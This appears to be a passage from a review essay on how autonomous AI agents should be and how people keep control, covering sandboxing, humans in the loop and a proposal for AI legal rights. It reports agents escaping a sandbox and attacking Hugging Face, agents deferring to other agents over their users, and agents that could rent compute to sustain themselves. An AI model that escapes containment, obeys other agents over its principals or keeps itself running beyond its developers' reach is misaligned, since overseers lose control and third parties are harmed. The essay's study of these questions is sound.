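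The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is the easiest to dispute. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention people who think fully autonomous systems would help science understand intelligence or make up for human error. They also discuss the hope that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can, would help with problems such as hunger and climate change, but they reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. Feng and colleagues describe a narrower exception, in which the material is too complicated for the user to follow and the user's interventions may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided. They think careful development of a level 5 agent might be justified in such a case, or in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only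 for a system that is wholly contained, reliably aligned with what people want and significantly limited in what it can do.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which defends agents that act within a scope their users have delegated. They argue that people who are entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, which could compare prices, challenge unfair charges or cancel subscriptions. Such help is now available mainly to people who can afford lawyers and assistants, and websites that block every agent as a "malicious bot" deny it to users. The two positions are closer than they look, because an agent that can do only what its user is entitled to do has a limit that somebody else set. Pattison and colleagues want agents to have more freedom to act, but they do not want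 them to have their own goals.

It is harder to say how people would keep control in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will approve requests without reading them. They also point out that an agent that needs one click before it can earn money is hardly less risky than one that needs none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that having a person in the loop is often impractical, for instance when a chat application makes decisions for millions of users. It describes another safeguard, sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect. Sandboxing does not depend on anyone's attention, but it can fail. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents in July, but they got out, which led to the attack on Hugging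 Face.

Others are more concerned with the order of development. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that the rush towards full autonomy is premature and that systems in which people and agents work together should come first. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that time may be short, because agents could soon pay for and extend their own operation. People already use agents to trade and do paid freelance work. An agent that could also rent its own computers would no longer depend on a developer to keep it running, the one thing the July agents could not arrange for themselves. It might still be pursuing a goal that a person had given it and since forgotten.

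At the other extreme, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes legal rights for AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people. It argues mainly from human safety rather than the systems' welfare, on the grounds that an AI with something to lose under the law would have less reason to steal or rebel. The post draws on a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, and concedes that the idea would look risky and be very unpopular.

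The proposal depends on AI systems having fairly stable interests of their own, which legal rights could protect and penalties could threaten. The July agents do not fit this assumption well. Several gave up their own prospects within hours because other agents asked them to, so it would have been hard to deter them by threatening those prospects.
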